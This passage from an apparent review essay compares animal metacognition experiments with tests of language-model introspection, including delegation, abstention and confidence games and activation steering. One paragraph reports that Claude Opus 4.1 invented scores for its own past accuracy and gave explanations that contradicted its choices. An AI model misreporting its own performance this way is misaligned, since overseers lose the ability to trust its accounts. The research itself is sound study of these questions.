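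### What people say about their own doubts

The argument by analogy from people to monkeys assumes that a person who opts out is surveying her own knowledge (Comstock 2019, *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*).

Carruthers and Williams doubt this premise. Someone who explains a choice afterwards may be interpreting her own behaviour, much as she would interpret a stranger's. Even if she was aware of her doubt at the time, the doubt may have caused the choice and her awareness of it may have played no part. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often misidentify the causes of their actions. The similarity between monkeys and people may therefore mean that both made first-order decisions, and that only the people later described theirs in terms of knowledge.

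The developmental psychologist Josef Perner distinguishes being in a state from knowing that one is in it. A monkey that can't tell whether a box is dense is in a state of uncertainty. Opting out shows that the uncertainty affects its behaviour, but not that the monkey knows it is uncertain. The gap can be wide in young children. *Metacognition of Ignorance* (Perner, 2011) describes children who are asked whether they know what is inside a box. They often guess, and until some age between four and six they can't say whether they were guessing or really knew.

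Perner also denies that judging a task to be difficult requires self-knowledge. Whether someone says "This room is hot" depends on their body, but the remark is about the room. A monkey's judgment that a trial is hard might likewise depend on its own abilities and still be about the trial. This weakens the transfer tests as evidence of self-knowledge, because a monkey could carry a sense of difficulty from one task to another without thinking about itself.

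### Monitoring without concepts

The philosopher Joëlle Proust replies that Carruthers and Perner have set the standard too high. In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, Proust (2019) distinguishes two forms of metacognition. The declarative form, which she calls conceptual, uses ideas about minds, such as "I don't know this" or "I'm bad at names". In the procedural form, which needs no such ideas, an animal or person monitors a mental activity through feelings that the activity produces, and uses them to decide whether to continue, stop or look for help.

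These feelings come from how the mind handles a task, not from what the task is about. A name that comes to mind quickly feels familiar, and a question that brings up several competing answers feels difficult. The mind learns from experience which of these signs tend to come before success. Proust calls this learning from internal feedback, and contrasts it with learning which stimulus brings food. Proust and Perner agree that the feeling is closer to "this is difficult" than to "I am uncertain", but they disagree about whether it counts as metacognition.

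Some signs of uncertainty may come from the body. Allritz, McEwen and Call (2021), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty*, recorded three chimpanzees choosing between pictures on a touch screen after they had learned to touch five pictures in a fixed order. All three moved their hands back and forth more often when the choice was harder. An observer can see this wavering and the chimpanzee can feel it, so it doesn't fit easily into Hampton's distinction between public and private cues.

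Proust's best evidence comes from children, because researchers can compare what they do with what they say. In a 2013 experiment by Markus Paulus, Proust and Beate Sodian, children aged about three and a half learned which object went with which animal and then chose from four possible answers. They rated their confidence by pointing to one of five faces. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they had remembered than for pairs they had not. But they looked longer at the confident faces when they had been right, so their eye movements contained information about their memory that their deliberate ratings did not.

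Carruthers says that calling this metacognition makes the word trivial, since it would also cover how the brain predicts and corrects arm movements. Proust answers that procedural metacognition uses conscious feelings to guide decisions by the whole person or animal about mental tasks, such as remembering and searching. Someone about to jump a stream, by contrast, asks whether they can jump it, not whether they know enough to. Proust's reply depends on animals having such conscious feelings, for which she offers only indirect evidence, such as similarities between animal and human brains.

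The two sides have moved closer together. Proust says that what Carruthers calls curiosity may be much the same thing as a metacognitive feeling. In 2022 Carruthers and Williams accepted that curiosity and failed memory searches involve a representation with the content "unknown", and that animals appraise how much mental effort they are using. They still rejected other claims about metacognition in animals.

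### Doubt as a high-level state

Smith and his colleagues go further than Proust and argue that an animal at the limit of its perception needs a higher level of thought. Smith, Jackson and Church (2019), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty*, return to the dolphin, whose escapes peaked near 2085 Hz, about an eighth of a semitone below the 2100 Hz tone. They consider it very unlikely that any animal could hear 2085 Hz as a separate, in-between tone, especially with about a minute between tones. The dolphin therefore had no third kind of sound to associate with the third paddle, and couldn't tell which of two possible sounds it had heard.

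Smith and colleagues compare this to a person in the shower who wonders whether the phone is ringing. The person says "I don't know if the phone is ringing", not that there is a stimulus halfway between ringing and silence. Smith and colleagues take the "I" as a sign that the thought is no longer just about the world. They also argue that the tendencies to give each answer are equally strong at the threshold, so some higher process must decide.

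Smith and colleagues claim that decisions to opt out use more of the mind, and brain imaging in people is consistent with this. In a 2015 study by Erick Paul and colleagues, correct "sparse" and "dense" answers mainly activated visual areas and areas involved in learning from reward. Opting out activated a much wider network, including the prefrontal cortex. Smith and colleagues predict that macaques will show a similar pattern.

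There is good evidence that opting out is a deliberate, demanding decision. But a person can wonder whether the phone is ringing while thinking only about the phone, and she may think about herself only when she puts her doubt into words. Carruthers accepts that opting out depends on high-level control, so the involvement of brain areas that support such control doesn't distinguish his account from Smith's.

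### Looking for different predictions

All of these accounts predict that an animal will skip hard trials, and can explain why it also does so in new tasks. Researchers therefore need a case in which an animal that monitors its uncertainty should behave differently from one that only acts on it.

Carruthers predicted that people who have difficulty thinking about mental states, including some autistic people, would opt out as well as anyone else but would judge their own uncertainty less accurately. In 2019 Toby Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and two colleagues gave autistic and non-autistic adults an opt-out task modelled on the monkey experiments and a task in which they reported their confidence. The autistic group did as well as the other group at opting out but worse at reporting confidence. In both groups, scores on the two tasks were almost uncorrelated.

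Carruthers and Williams conclude that opting out isn't metacognitive, because procedural monitoring should feed into people's reports and so produce some correlation. But a weak correlation also fits Proust's theory, which implies two partly separate abilities, and the 2013 experiment with children found something similar. The correlation could also be weak if either task measured differences between people unreliably. The result is a stronger objection to the argument by analogy, because it suggests that opting out as monkeys do requires little of the ability people use to report their doubts.

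In 2016 Louise Goupil and Sid Kouider hid a toy in one of two boxes while infants of 12 and 18 months watched. After a delay, the infants pointed to a box and could search it, but the toy was out of reach in a hidden pocket. The researchers measured how long each infant kept searching. Proust argues that if the strength of the memory alone drove the search, search time should have depended only on the delay. But it also depended on whether the infant had pointed to the right box, as long as the infants were still choosing the right box more often than chance.

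This argument does not account for differences in memory strength after the same delay. An infant with a stronger memory of the hiding place is more likely both to point correctly and to keep searching. Carruthers can therefore explain the result without monitoring, much as Crystal and Foote explained why Hampton's monkeys did better on tests they had chosen to take.

Proust also cites a 2014 experiment in which monkeys collected tokens for right answers and lost all of them after an error. Before answering, a monkey could cash in its tokens, but then had to sit through a timeout. The monkeys did this mostly when they were unsure. Proust concludes that they combined their uncertainty with what they stood to lose. Carruthers's risk-weighing monkey would do the same, since a 55% chance of success is a much worse gamble with ten tokens at stake than with one.

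### When confidence and memory come apart

If a monkey's bet reflects the memory that produced its answer, anything that changes its bets should also change its accuracy. If the monkey makes a separate estimate of how well it is doing, that estimate can be wrong while the memory stays the same. Perner draws the same distinction between being in a state and knowing about it. Researchers can test for it by trying to change either the monkey's bets or its accuracy without changing the other.

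Ferrigno and colleagues' monkeys bet more on high-contrast pictures, even though they didn't remember them any better. People have similar metacognitive illusions. In *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, Hampton (2019) infers that the monkeys' confidence is based on different information from their answers.

The illusion is evidence against the simplest first-order account, in which a vivid memory leads directly to both a right answer and a high bet. It suggests that the monkeys estimated their chance of success separately and based that estimate partly on contrast, which an observer could also see. Proust thinks procedural metacognition works this way. It is not introspection in the sense of access to a private state, because a monkey reading the strength of its memory directly would not have been misled by contrast.

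### Confidence in the brain

Brain recordings can show whether an animal has a signal of likely success before it acts on that signal. In 2008 Adam Kepecs and colleagues reported such signals in rats. A rat smelled a mixture of two odours and went to one side or the other to report which was stronger. In a version with a delayed reward, the rat could wait for it or give up and start a new trial, and how long it waited served as a measure of its confidence.

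According to Proust, the activity of about 20% of the neurons recorded in the rats' orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain just above the eyes, predicted whether the choice was right. This activity tracked the accuracy of the choice, not just the reward the rat expected from that odour. A rat could choose correctly on one trial and wrongly on another with the same mixture, and its confidence could differ between the two. A rat that had only learned how often each mixture led to a reward would have been equally confident both times.

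A simple calculation shows how such differences could arise. Suppose a rat's impression of a mixture varies around the mixture's true value with a standard deviation of 1, and the boundary between the two answers is at 0. A hard mixture has a true value of 0.5 and an easy one has a value of 2. The rat chooses the answer on whichever side of the boundary its impression falls, and its confidence is the distance between the impression and the boundary.

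| Mixture | Accuracy | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (0.5) | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| Easy (2) | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

As the mixtures get easier, the rat's confidence rises on correct choices and falls on errors, because the rat gets an easy mixture wrong only when its impression of the odour is just on the wrong side of the boundary. A list of average rewards for each mixture could not produce this pattern. But the calculation uses only the rat's impression of the odour. Confidence of this kind is the same as the strength of belief that Carruthers describes, so a brain signal that tracks it is not evidence that the rat represents its own mind.

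Silencing part of the brain is a more direct test, because it can show whether judging a memory depends on something that the memory itself does not. In 2017 Kentaro Miyamoto and colleagues used brain imaging to find areas of the macaque frontal cortex that were active when monkeys judged their own memories. Temporarily silencing one of these areas impaired the monkeys' judgments about older memories, and silencing another impaired their judgments about recent ones. In both cases the monkeys recognised pictures as well as before. A 2018 study by the same group found that silencing the very front of the brain impaired judgments about pictures the monkeys had not seen, again without affecting recognition.

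These results are a problem for Carruthers's claim that a monkey needs only a memory to bet well. The monkeys could still use their memories to answer, but they bet as though something were missing. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* interprets similar dissociations as cases where monkeys know something but behave as if they don't. Carruthers could reply that the silenced areas turn a memory into an estimate of risk, which would make the missing step a judgment about the trial. But he would then have to give up the claim that the memory alone is enough.

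The 2022 brain-stimulation study of macaques found the same kind of split in perception. Four monkeys chose the sharper or the blurrier of two pictures and then bet waiting time on their answer. The researchers stimulated area 46d in only two, Neptune and Uranus. In both, a pulse 100 milliseconds after the pictures appeared lowered metacognitive efficiency without reliably changing accuracy, reaction time or average waiting time. A pulse 100 milliseconds after the answer had no such effect. Both pulses make the same click and tap, so distraction probably doesn't explain the effect.

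The researchers could measure the full waiting time only on errors and on some test trials. In these trials, after sham stimulation, each extra second of waiting was associated with 16% higher odds of having been right for Neptune and 19% for Uranus. After real stimulation during the judgment, this relationship nearly disappeared in both monkeys. Their metacognitive scores, calculated from all trials, fell but stayed above zero.

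Slower answers went with shorter waits only after this early stimulation, and the link was weak, with a correlation of −0.195 that accounts for about 4% of the variation in waiting time. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance* suggests only that the monkeys may have been using their hesitation as a cue. Allritz and colleagues cite an analysis of 76 human datasets in which slower answers went with lower confidence, with an average correlation of −0.24. Without stimulation, then, the monkeys' confidence depended less on hesitation than people's usually does.

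The monkeys' metacognitive efficiency on this task also did not reliably correlate with their efficiency on a memory task, although their accuracy on the two tasks was correlated. One would expect some correlation in efficiency if the monkeys used a single faculty to examine their own minds, or a single general faculty to estimate risk. The finding therefore fits poorly with both the idea of a single introspective faculty and Carruthers's account, though it comes from only four animals.

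Behavioural experiments almost always change something the animal can perceive, such as a delay, a picture or a payoff, so a critic can suggest that the animal responded to that change. Researchers can instead silence a brain area and alter only the animal's judgment of its own performance, leaving the task and the animal's accuracy unchanged. This is the best evidence that the judgment is a separate process. It doesn't establish what the process represents, and the same difficulty arises with signals inside language models.

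One way to find out is to compare two kinds of risk. A monkey could have a 60% chance of food because its memory is poor, or because the computer gives food at random on 60% of trials. If a brain area responded to both in the same way, it would be estimating risk, as Carruthers's first-order account implies. If it responded only when the risk came from a weak memory or a poor view, its activity would carry information about the monkey's own state, and the first-order account would be much harder to defend.

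## How does the animal design translate to a language model?

To find out whether a monkey distinguishes a poor memory from an unreliable food dispenser, researchers would have to train it with both. With a language model, they could make a similar comparison with two prompts. One would contain questions that the model gets right 60% of the time, and every right answer would count. The other would contain questions that the model almost always gets right, but would state that only 60% of right answers, chosen at random, will count. This convenience is a large part of the method's appeal, but nearly every part of the animal experiment changes when it is adapted for a language model.

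| Part | Animal version | Language model version |
|---|---|---|
| Primary task | Classify a tone or box, or find a remembered picture | Answer a factual or reasoning question |
| Graded difficulty | A physical scale, such as pixel density or delay | No physical scale, so researchers estimate difficulty from scores or from the model's probabilities |
| Opt-out response | A third paddle or a decline button | An extra answer option, or handing the question to a teammate |
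| Payoff | Food and timeouts, learned over many trials | A goal or rule that the prompt describes |
| Forced trials | Separate trials mixed in with the chosen ones | The same questions, in a run without the opt-out |
| Transfer test | New stimuli or a new task | A new subject, answer format or rule for opting out |

Hampton's four criteria apply to language models without change, but getting scores to vary takes more work. An experimenter can make a box of pixels harder to classify by moving its density closer to the boundary between categories, but the difficulty of a question depends on what the model learned in training. Ackerman therefore began with a baseline test without an opt-out. Models averaged between 30% and 75% on its multiple-choice questions, so there were plenty of errors for checking whether their later choices tracked them.

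### Instructions in place of training

Brown's monkeys needed at least 3,600 trials to learn to decline the hardest displays, and a third of them never did. A model can be told the rule in a few sentences. In Ackerman's game, the model and a teammate try to answer as many questions correctly as possible between them, and the prompt includes an invented record of how well the teammate did on earlier questions. The model should answer when its own chance of being right is higher than the teammate's.

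Suppose the model would get 50 of 100 questions right, and the teammate gets 60% right whatever the question. If the model hands over every question, the team scores 60. If it keeps 50 questions at random, the team scores about 25 + 30 = 55. If it keeps exactly the 50 it would get right, the team scores 50 + 30 = 80. A score well above 60 would show that the model's choices track its own errors, but not how.

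The experimenter can also change the stakes by editing a number. In one phase of their experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold, which they varied. A monkey, by contrast, has to experience new rewards before it changes its threshold.

A prompt that sets a payoff can also give a model other reasons to abstain. When Kumaran's group first let models abstain, the prompt advised them to play safe and warned that some questions might have no correct option, though every question had one. A model could have abstained because it judged all the options wrong, which is a judgment about the question and not about its own knowledge. The instructions also work only if the model follows them. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on 4% of questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

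### A reward history that outsiders cannot see

Animal researchers usually know which responses they have rewarded, so Crystal and Foote could suspect that an old joystick habit explained one result. A language model's reward history comes mostly from post-training, the stage after it learns to predict text, when developers shape how it responds to people, partly by rewarding some answers over others. Outsiders often cannot inspect this stage.

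If developers rewarded a model for admitting ignorance about a topic such as recent sports results, it might decline questions about sport whether or not it knew the answers. This would be an environmental cue association in Hampton's sense, formed before the experiment began. Ackerman accepts that some models may have learned which types of question they are bad at, but doubts that this explains everything, because models from several companies succeeded, including on obscure facts that developers are unlikely to have prepared them for. The point about obscure facts is not very strong, since a general habit of declining obscure-looking questions would apply to them too.

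Post-training can also affect how readily a model opts out, just as a monkey's taste for the lesser food affects how readily it does. Ackerman suspects that post-training has made some models reluctant to rely on a teammate. A low rate of opting out may therefore be weak evidence of what a model can monitor.

A language model has much less opportunity than an animal to learn by association during the test. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while it answers, and the experimenter can withhold all feedback, whereas Smith's group could only delay it. Critics have to look for the association in the model's earlier training or in the examples in the prompt.

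### Asking the same question twice

Animal researchers can only estimate from forced trials how a subject would have done on the trials it declined. A researcher testing a language model can ask the same question in two conversations, one with an opt-out and one without. No memory carries over between them unless the experimenter supplies it. Every question the model declines in one conversation then has a scored answer from the other, so the researcher can compare right and wrong answers question by question instead of comparing averages.

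The forced answer is still only an imperfect guide to what the model would have said if it had not opted out. On questions they chose to answer, the models Ackerman tested departed from their baseline answer nearly 30% of the time, although nothing in the game gave them a reason to change. Some opt-outs that look mistaken may therefore have been right given the model's state at the time.

Repeating a question also helps separate the question's difficulty from the model's confidence on one occasion. Kumaran's group had GPT-4o answer each question 20 times with the options in different orders, and used the share of right answers as a difficulty score. Because the order affects its answer, the model's confidence on a single run can be well above or below what this score would suggest. Basile's group made similar use of chance variation in monkeys' memory.

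The researchers then fitted an equation for the probability of abstaining:

*P*(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty score)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If β₂ is far from zero, the model abstains partly according to how hard the question is in general, which an outsider could estimate too. If only β₁ is far from zero, its choices follow its confidence on that occasion. With β₀ = 4, β₁ = −8 and β₂ = 0, the model abstains on 88% of questions when its confidence is 25%, on half when it is 50% and on 12% when it is 75%. Raising β₀ to 6 makes it abstain on half of questions at 75% confidence instead, without making its choices any less consistent. The equation therefore separates a model's willingness to abstain from how closely its abstentions follow its confidence.

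### Reading the signal directly

Kepecs and his colleagues had to record from individual neurons to find a confidence signal in rats. A language model produces a similar signal whenever it writes, because it gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. When the answer must be a single digit from 1 to 4, the probabilities of those four tokens show how strongly the model favours its choice.

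Ackerman summarises the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options by their entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. If one of four options has 97% and the others have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. If all four have 25%, it is 2 bits, the maximum. Entropy gives researchers a graded measure of uncertainty even on questions that the model got right.

A language model doesn't have direct access to its output probabilities while it chooses a token, because its final layer produces them last. Ackerman thinks it may have access to an earlier internal signal that correlates with them. A correlation between the entropy of these probabilities and opting out therefore suggests that such a signal exists but does not identify it. Several models in the study, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, did not return probabilities to outside users.

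When researchers have a model's weights, they can also read and change its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Kumaran's group did this with Gemma 3 27B, using 25 questions on which the model had strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was slight. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the two sets differed in confidence but not in accuracy. The researchers subtracted the average activations of one set from those of the other, then added the difference, or its negative, to the model's activations on other questions.

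Adding this pattern resembles using a magnetic pulse on a monkey's brain, but it makes no click that the subject could notice, and it can raise confidence as well as lower it. One weakness, which the pulse doesn't share, is that the pattern may carry a tendency to abstain as well as a level of confidence, because the researchers chose the questions by comparing the model's answer with the abstain option.

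### Hesitation on the page

Language models can show signs of uncertainty as visible as the dolphin's wavering at its paddles. Many now write out their reasoning before they answer, and each word they write becomes part of the input for the next. If a model writes "it could be 1974, or perhaps 1976" and then opts out, it may be responding to that sentence, which anyone else could also read and use to predict the opt-out.

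Experimenters can prevent this by not letting the model write anything first. Kumaran's group limited most of its models to three tokens of output, and Ackerman ran one version of the game in which the model produced only its decision to answer or delegate. Ackerman's version also reduces response competition, because no answers compete with the delegate option for the same token. It still differs from Hampton's test, in which monkeys chose before they saw the test images. A closer match would show the model a question without its answer options, have it choose whether to take the question, and only then reveal the options.

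Asking for confidence after an answer raises a separate problem, because the model may have less information than an animal would. Kumaran's group showed each model its earlier answer in a new conversation and asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A monkey that bets on its answer has just chosen it and may still have the memory it relied on. The model has only the text of the question and the answer, which another model could rate just as easily. If it has any advantage over that other model, that advantage must come from working through the question again with the same weights.

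### One definition for different minds

Comparing monkeys with models requires a definition of introspection that doesn't assume a human mind. In *What forms could introspective systems take?*, Kammerer and Frankish (2023) suggest one for a research programme on possible forms of introspection in any kind of system. On their definition, a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states and can use that information to control its behaviour as it goes. It does not have to represent them *as* mental states, so it needs no concept of belief or doubt.

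Kammerer and Frankish sort possible forms of introspection by three features: whether they are direct or indirect, whether their output is closer to a sensation or a belief, and whether they are fixed or can change through learning. A direct form is like a thermometer, which responds to the temperature itself, while an indirect form is like a weather app, which gets the temperature through a long chain of devices. A mind might also have one introspective process or many. Kammerer and Frankish suggest that artificial systems could benefit from several independent monitors, since an attacker might disable one.

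They also imagine a creature, called a controller, that is aware of its states only as abilities. When a person would notice that they remember a PIN, a controller would notice only that it can withdraw money. A controller should do well on opt-out tests, which require the subject to judge only whether it can succeed on a trial. A model that passes such a test may therefore have a sense of what it can do without any sense of what it believes.

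The definition has been criticised as too broad. It counts a subject as introspecting even if it works out its own state from its visible behaviour, so it would include a monkey that judged its chances by its own wavering. Stoljar, in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, compares the programme to a study of "bistrospection", the ability to represent local restaurants. Many systems can do that, but they have too little in common to form a subject of study. Stoljar would limit introspection to conscious states and to processes distinct from those we use to learn about other people's states.

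The second restriction is useful for testing models because a researcher can check whether an outsider with the same information performs as well as the model. The first isn't useful for this because no opt-out test can establish that a state is conscious.

In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova objects that the definition fails to separate introspection from the self-regulation found in many complex systems. Zakharova also argues that models' reports about themselves rest on public text, which could equally support a judgment about another system, and that a model lacks the lasting self that introspection requires. The objection about public text is the familiar problem of public cues. The lack of a lasting self matters less here, since researchers have never required a monkey to demonstrate one before crediting it with monitoring a memory.

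Ackerman argues that introspection should mean the same thing in people, animals and AI, even if each carries it out differently, so that researchers can build on earlier work. Ackerman's definition is stricter than Kammerer and Frankish's. It requires an internal representation in which a subject, an "I", takes an attitude such as belief or doubt towards one of its own states, and the state must be closely connected to the representation. With a single definition, researchers can at least hold models and monkeys to the same standard. But Carruthers and Perner deny that opting out reveals any such "I" in monkeys, and the same objection would apply to a model that made the same choices.

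### What the primate evidence satisfies

In *Studies of Primate Metacognition are Relevant to Determining What Form Introspection Could*, Englund and Beran check the primate evidence against the three conditions in Kammerer and Frankish's definition. They conclude that primates' choices target their current mental states and that primates use those states to control behaviour, but they are agnostic about whether primates represent the states.

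The argument that the choices target mental states relies partly on the monkey that got delayed feedback, but that monkey could also have opted out by generalizing what it learned from the easy boxes.

Englund and Beran think some of the strongest evidence for metacognitive control comes from a test of patience. Four chimpanzees watched food pile up and could take it at any time, but taking it ended the supply. They waited longer when they had toys to play with, which could mean only that toys are distracting. The experimenters therefore added a condition in which the same amounts of food arrived after the same waits but out of reach, so the chimpanzees had no need to restrain themselves. Three of the four played with the toys more when the food was within reach. Englund and Beran suggest that the chimpanzees were somewhat aware that they might give in, and distracted themselves. With only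 four animals, it is hard to rule out that they played more because food within reach excited them and made them restless.

Englund and Beran say that researchers may never know whether animals represent mental states as such. They point out that Kammerer and Frankish's definition of introspection doesn't require this, and conclude that the animals' processes can count as introspective. But the definition still requires a representation of some kind, so loosening the standard for what it must contain doesn't address Crystal and Foote's doubt that the monkey needs one at all.

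As with animals, the hard part is showing that a model's confidence signal represents its own state and not just the difficulty of the question. An opt-out test can show that the model's behaviour depends on its confidence, and activations can show where the signal is, but neither is enough to tell these two possibilities apart.

### Measures and combinations of tests

Stephen Fleming, a co-author of *How to measure metacognition*, responded to Kammerer and Frankish by proposing a common set of measures in *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023). Psychophysics is the study of how responses depend on measurable properties of a stimulus. The paper recommends methods that separate introspective capacity from response bias and from skill at the primary task.

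Tests of language models need both corrections, because post-training shifts how willing models are to opt out and their accuracy varies widely. Suitable tasks are hard to find because most existing tests use four-option or open-ended questions, which don't suit the usual efficiency ratio. Researchers could give models two-way judgments, as Servajean and Servajean did, but this would test a narrower range of knowledge.

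In *Studying Introspection in Animals and AIs*, Browning and Veit recommend several independent tests in different modalities, each relying on different assumptions. If the tests agree, introspection is a more likely explanation than a quirk of one task. They describe experiments in which pigs learned to press a lever to indicate anxiety, and did so whether the anxiety came from a drug, unfamiliar objects or the expectation of a shock. These situations look very different to an observer, so the lever presses are more likely to depend on the state the situations share.

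Researchers could copy this design by lowering a model's confidence in different ways, such as asking about an obscure person, blurring an image it has to read, or changing its activations. If the model monitors its confidence and has learned to use an opt-out response for questions about obscure people, it should use the same response in the other cases.

### Without shared ancestry

People and monkeys inherited much of their brains from common ancestors, and both need to decide when to rely on a memory. So when they behave alike on a test, it is reasonable to guess that they use a similar mechanism. Browning and Veit point out that inferences about animals often depend on background knowledge about evolution, the functions of mental abilities and similarities to people, and that this knowledge is missing or much less reliable for AI. A model might match human performance in a very different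 way. Steyvers and Peters find that people and models can look quite alike in their metacognition while many differences remain.

A mistake shared with humans is harder to interpret in a language model than in a monkey. Monkeys, like people, are overconfident about their memory for high-contrast pictures. University of Rochester's *Monkey sees. . . monkey knows?* reports that scientists there see such shared illusions as a sign that metacognition could have an evolutionary basis. This is plausible because nobody taught the monkeys the mistake. A language model that made the same mistake might have picked it up from human writing.

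Even among animals, ancestry is an imprecise guide. Capuchins and rhesus macaques are both monkeys, yet they use the opt-out response very differently. Octopuses and their relatives are only distantly related to us, and *Can We Use the Study of Introspection to Assess Decision-Making and Understand* (2023) says that researchers can judge their internal processes only by behaviour. Kammerer and Frankish think such distant species could be especially informative, because any introspection they have is less likely to be inherited from an ancestor we share.

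Browning and Veit suggest replacing the evolutionary question with a design question, by asking what kind of introspection would be useful to a machine given its purpose. For instance, a care robot might need to understand its own states to understand the people it looks after.

Applied to a language model, this approach gives a reason to expect some self-monitoring, but also a reason to expect a good substitute for it. A model learns to predict text by many different writers, so it benefits from knowing which facts people tend to know, which is a public cue. Knowing which facts it has itself stored becomes useful mainly if post-training penalises wrong answers more than admissions of ignorance.

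Stronger experimental evidence can make up for a model's lack of shared ancestry with humans. Suppose a subject that monitors itself passes a certain test 90% of the time, and one that uses only public cues passes 30% of the time. A pass then triples the odds that the subject monitors itself. If shared ancestry makes someone 50% confident that monkeys monitor themselves, one pass raises that to 75%. Someone who starts at 10% for a model reaches only 25% after one pass, but 75% after three independent passes.

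This arithmetic holds only if the tests are independent, as Browning and Veit require. A model that had learned from text which facts are obscure could use that knowledge to pass tests on history, chemistry and sport, so its three passes would be little more evidence than one.

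## What have language models done when allowed to pass, delegate or ask for help?

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model can hand questions to a teammate. Ackerman designed the game so that knowing which facts are obscure would be less useful, then measured how much models still relied on that knowledge. Other researchers have since let models abstain, withdraw an answer or pay for help, and some of them tested models from late 2026.

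### The Delegate Game

Ackerman tested 17 models, all released between early 2024 and August 2025, on four sets of questions. Two sets used the 447 hard science questions in GPQA, which require reasoning, with and without their multiple-choice options. The other two used 500 questions from SimpleQA, which asks for short factual answers about obscure subjects. One kept the original format, and the other was multiple-choice, with wrong options written by Claude Opus 4. Models did not judge their knowledge of facts significantly better or worse than their reasoning, and the answer format made no significant difference.

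The teammate's invented record covered 50 earlier questions. It showed whether the teammate had answered each one correctly, and included the model's own answers without showing whether they were correct. The model therefore had to judge the abilities of one particular teammate, who might not find the same questions easy or hard as most people do. Ackerman hoped this would discourage models from delegating whatever a typical person would find difficult.

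Some questions still look harder than others, so Ackerman measured surface signs of difficulty, including the question's subject, length, share of non-alphabetic characters and, for GPQA, a human difficulty rating. When a model returned token probabilities, Ackerman also had it estimate what percentage of college-educated people would answer correctly.

The main measure was a partial correlation, which is the correlation between two variables after removing what each shares with a third. If delegating has a correlation of 0.40 with being wrong, and both have a correlation of 0.50 with how obscure the question looks, the partial correlation is (0.40 − 0.50 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²), or 0.20. In this example, half of the apparent self-knowledge comes from how obscure the question looks.

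For many models, the partial correlation between delegating a question and having gotten it wrong in the baseline test was reliably above zero. The highest value on any question set was 0.3, and few models succeeded on all four sets. Newer models generally did better.

A correlation of 0.3 is modest in practice. Leaving the controls aside, suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions right on its own and delegates 50. With a correlation of 0.3, it delegates 65% of the questions it would miss and 35% of those it would get right. If the teammate is right half the time, the team scores 57.5 instead of 50.

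A model scores well on this measure only if it has a signal of confidence, the signal is accurate and the model acts on it. The probabilities that models gave their answers were not very accurate, separating right answers from wrong ones with an area under the curve of between 0.5 (chance) and 0.75. A model could always act on a signal like this and still delegate many questions it would have got right.

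Ackerman therefore also correlated delegating with the entropy of the model's answer probabilities in the baseline test. This shows whether a model delegates more when it is uncertain between answers, even if its uncertainty doesn't match its errors. Most of the models that returned probabilities had significant correlations on both multiple-choice sets, and the highest was nearly 0.5. Correlations were weaker when models reasoned at length before answering, perhaps because they then gave almost all the probability to one option, so entropy varied little.

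### Better than either partner alone

A model that uses its confidence well should help its team score higher than the better partner would alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In the large majority of cases, the team scored well below the better partner.

One way models lost points was by delegating too little. Nearly all of them delegated more to a better teammate, but some were reluctant to delegate even when the teammate's record was perfect. OpenAI's models were the most consistent example. Four of them played on two question sets with two versions of the prompt, and they showed a significant bias towards answering in all but one case. This reluctance is a metacognitive bias rather than poor sensitivity.

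Models also delegated some kinds of questions they were good at. Nearly 30% of the surface features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy. For example, several models delegated more when the answer was a number, although they did better than average on those questions. In many cases, surface features were at least as closely related to delegation as the model's own errors or entropy were.

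Some models volunteered reasons for their choices when the prompt allowed it. Claude Opus 4.1 tracked its teammate's accuracy reasonably well but invented scores for itself. It claimed in one explanation to have got 64% of the earlier questions right and in another 36%, although nobody had marked its answers. Sometimes its decision contradicted the reasons it had just given. Such explanations would have been a poor guide to what determined the choice.

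### Passing, deciding first and stating confidence

Ackerman compared the Delegate Game with three simpler or stricter alternatives. The Pass Game had no teammate. A right answer earned a point, a wrong one lost a point and a pass earned nothing, so a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. The results were broadly similar, but passing was more closely related to the model's estimate of how many educated people would know the answer than delegating was. Delegating seemed more closely related to entropy than passing was, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The invented teammate therefore appears to have reduced the use of public cues, as Ackerman intended.

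Ackerman gave some of the models that had done well in the main game a decision-only version, in which they saw the question a second time only if they had chosen to answer. They generally still delegated when their baseline entropy had been high, but the relationship was weaker. Competition between possible answers and the delegate option may therefore explain part of the original result, though Ackerman notes that the awkward format may have confused the models.

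Ackerman also asked models how confident they were of getting each question right. These ratings were generally more closely related to surface signs of difficulty, and less closely to entropy, than choices in the Delegate Game were. Models seem to rely more on how hard a question looks when asked for their confidence than when playing the game. This favours the animal design over direct questioning, although the models still relied on surface signs to some extent in the game.

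### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman tested whether a model knows what its answer to a question would be, which is different from knowing that it can answer. Ackerman showed the model a question from the baseline test with its earlier answer hidden, told it that this answer had been wrong, whether or not it had, and asked for a different one. To comply, the model had to work out what it would have answered and then avoid it.

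Models sometimes change an answer for no clear reason, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the model was told that its response had been lost and asked to choose again. If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 50% after being told it was wrong, its score is the 30-point increase divided by the largest possible increase, 80 points, or 0.375. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

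A model could also change its answers more often without knowing what it had said. It might pick at random, pick an option it finds implausible, or make its choices more erratic. Ackerman checked for each of these in 12 models on the two multiple-choice sets:

- A model that picks at random should do no better than chance on questions it originally got wrong. Every model that changed its answers more after being told it was wrong did better than chance.
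- A model that picks implausible options should not favour the option that had been its second choice in the baseline test. Most models did favour it.
- A model that adds noise should spread its probability more evenly over the options than it did in the baseline test. Several models did.

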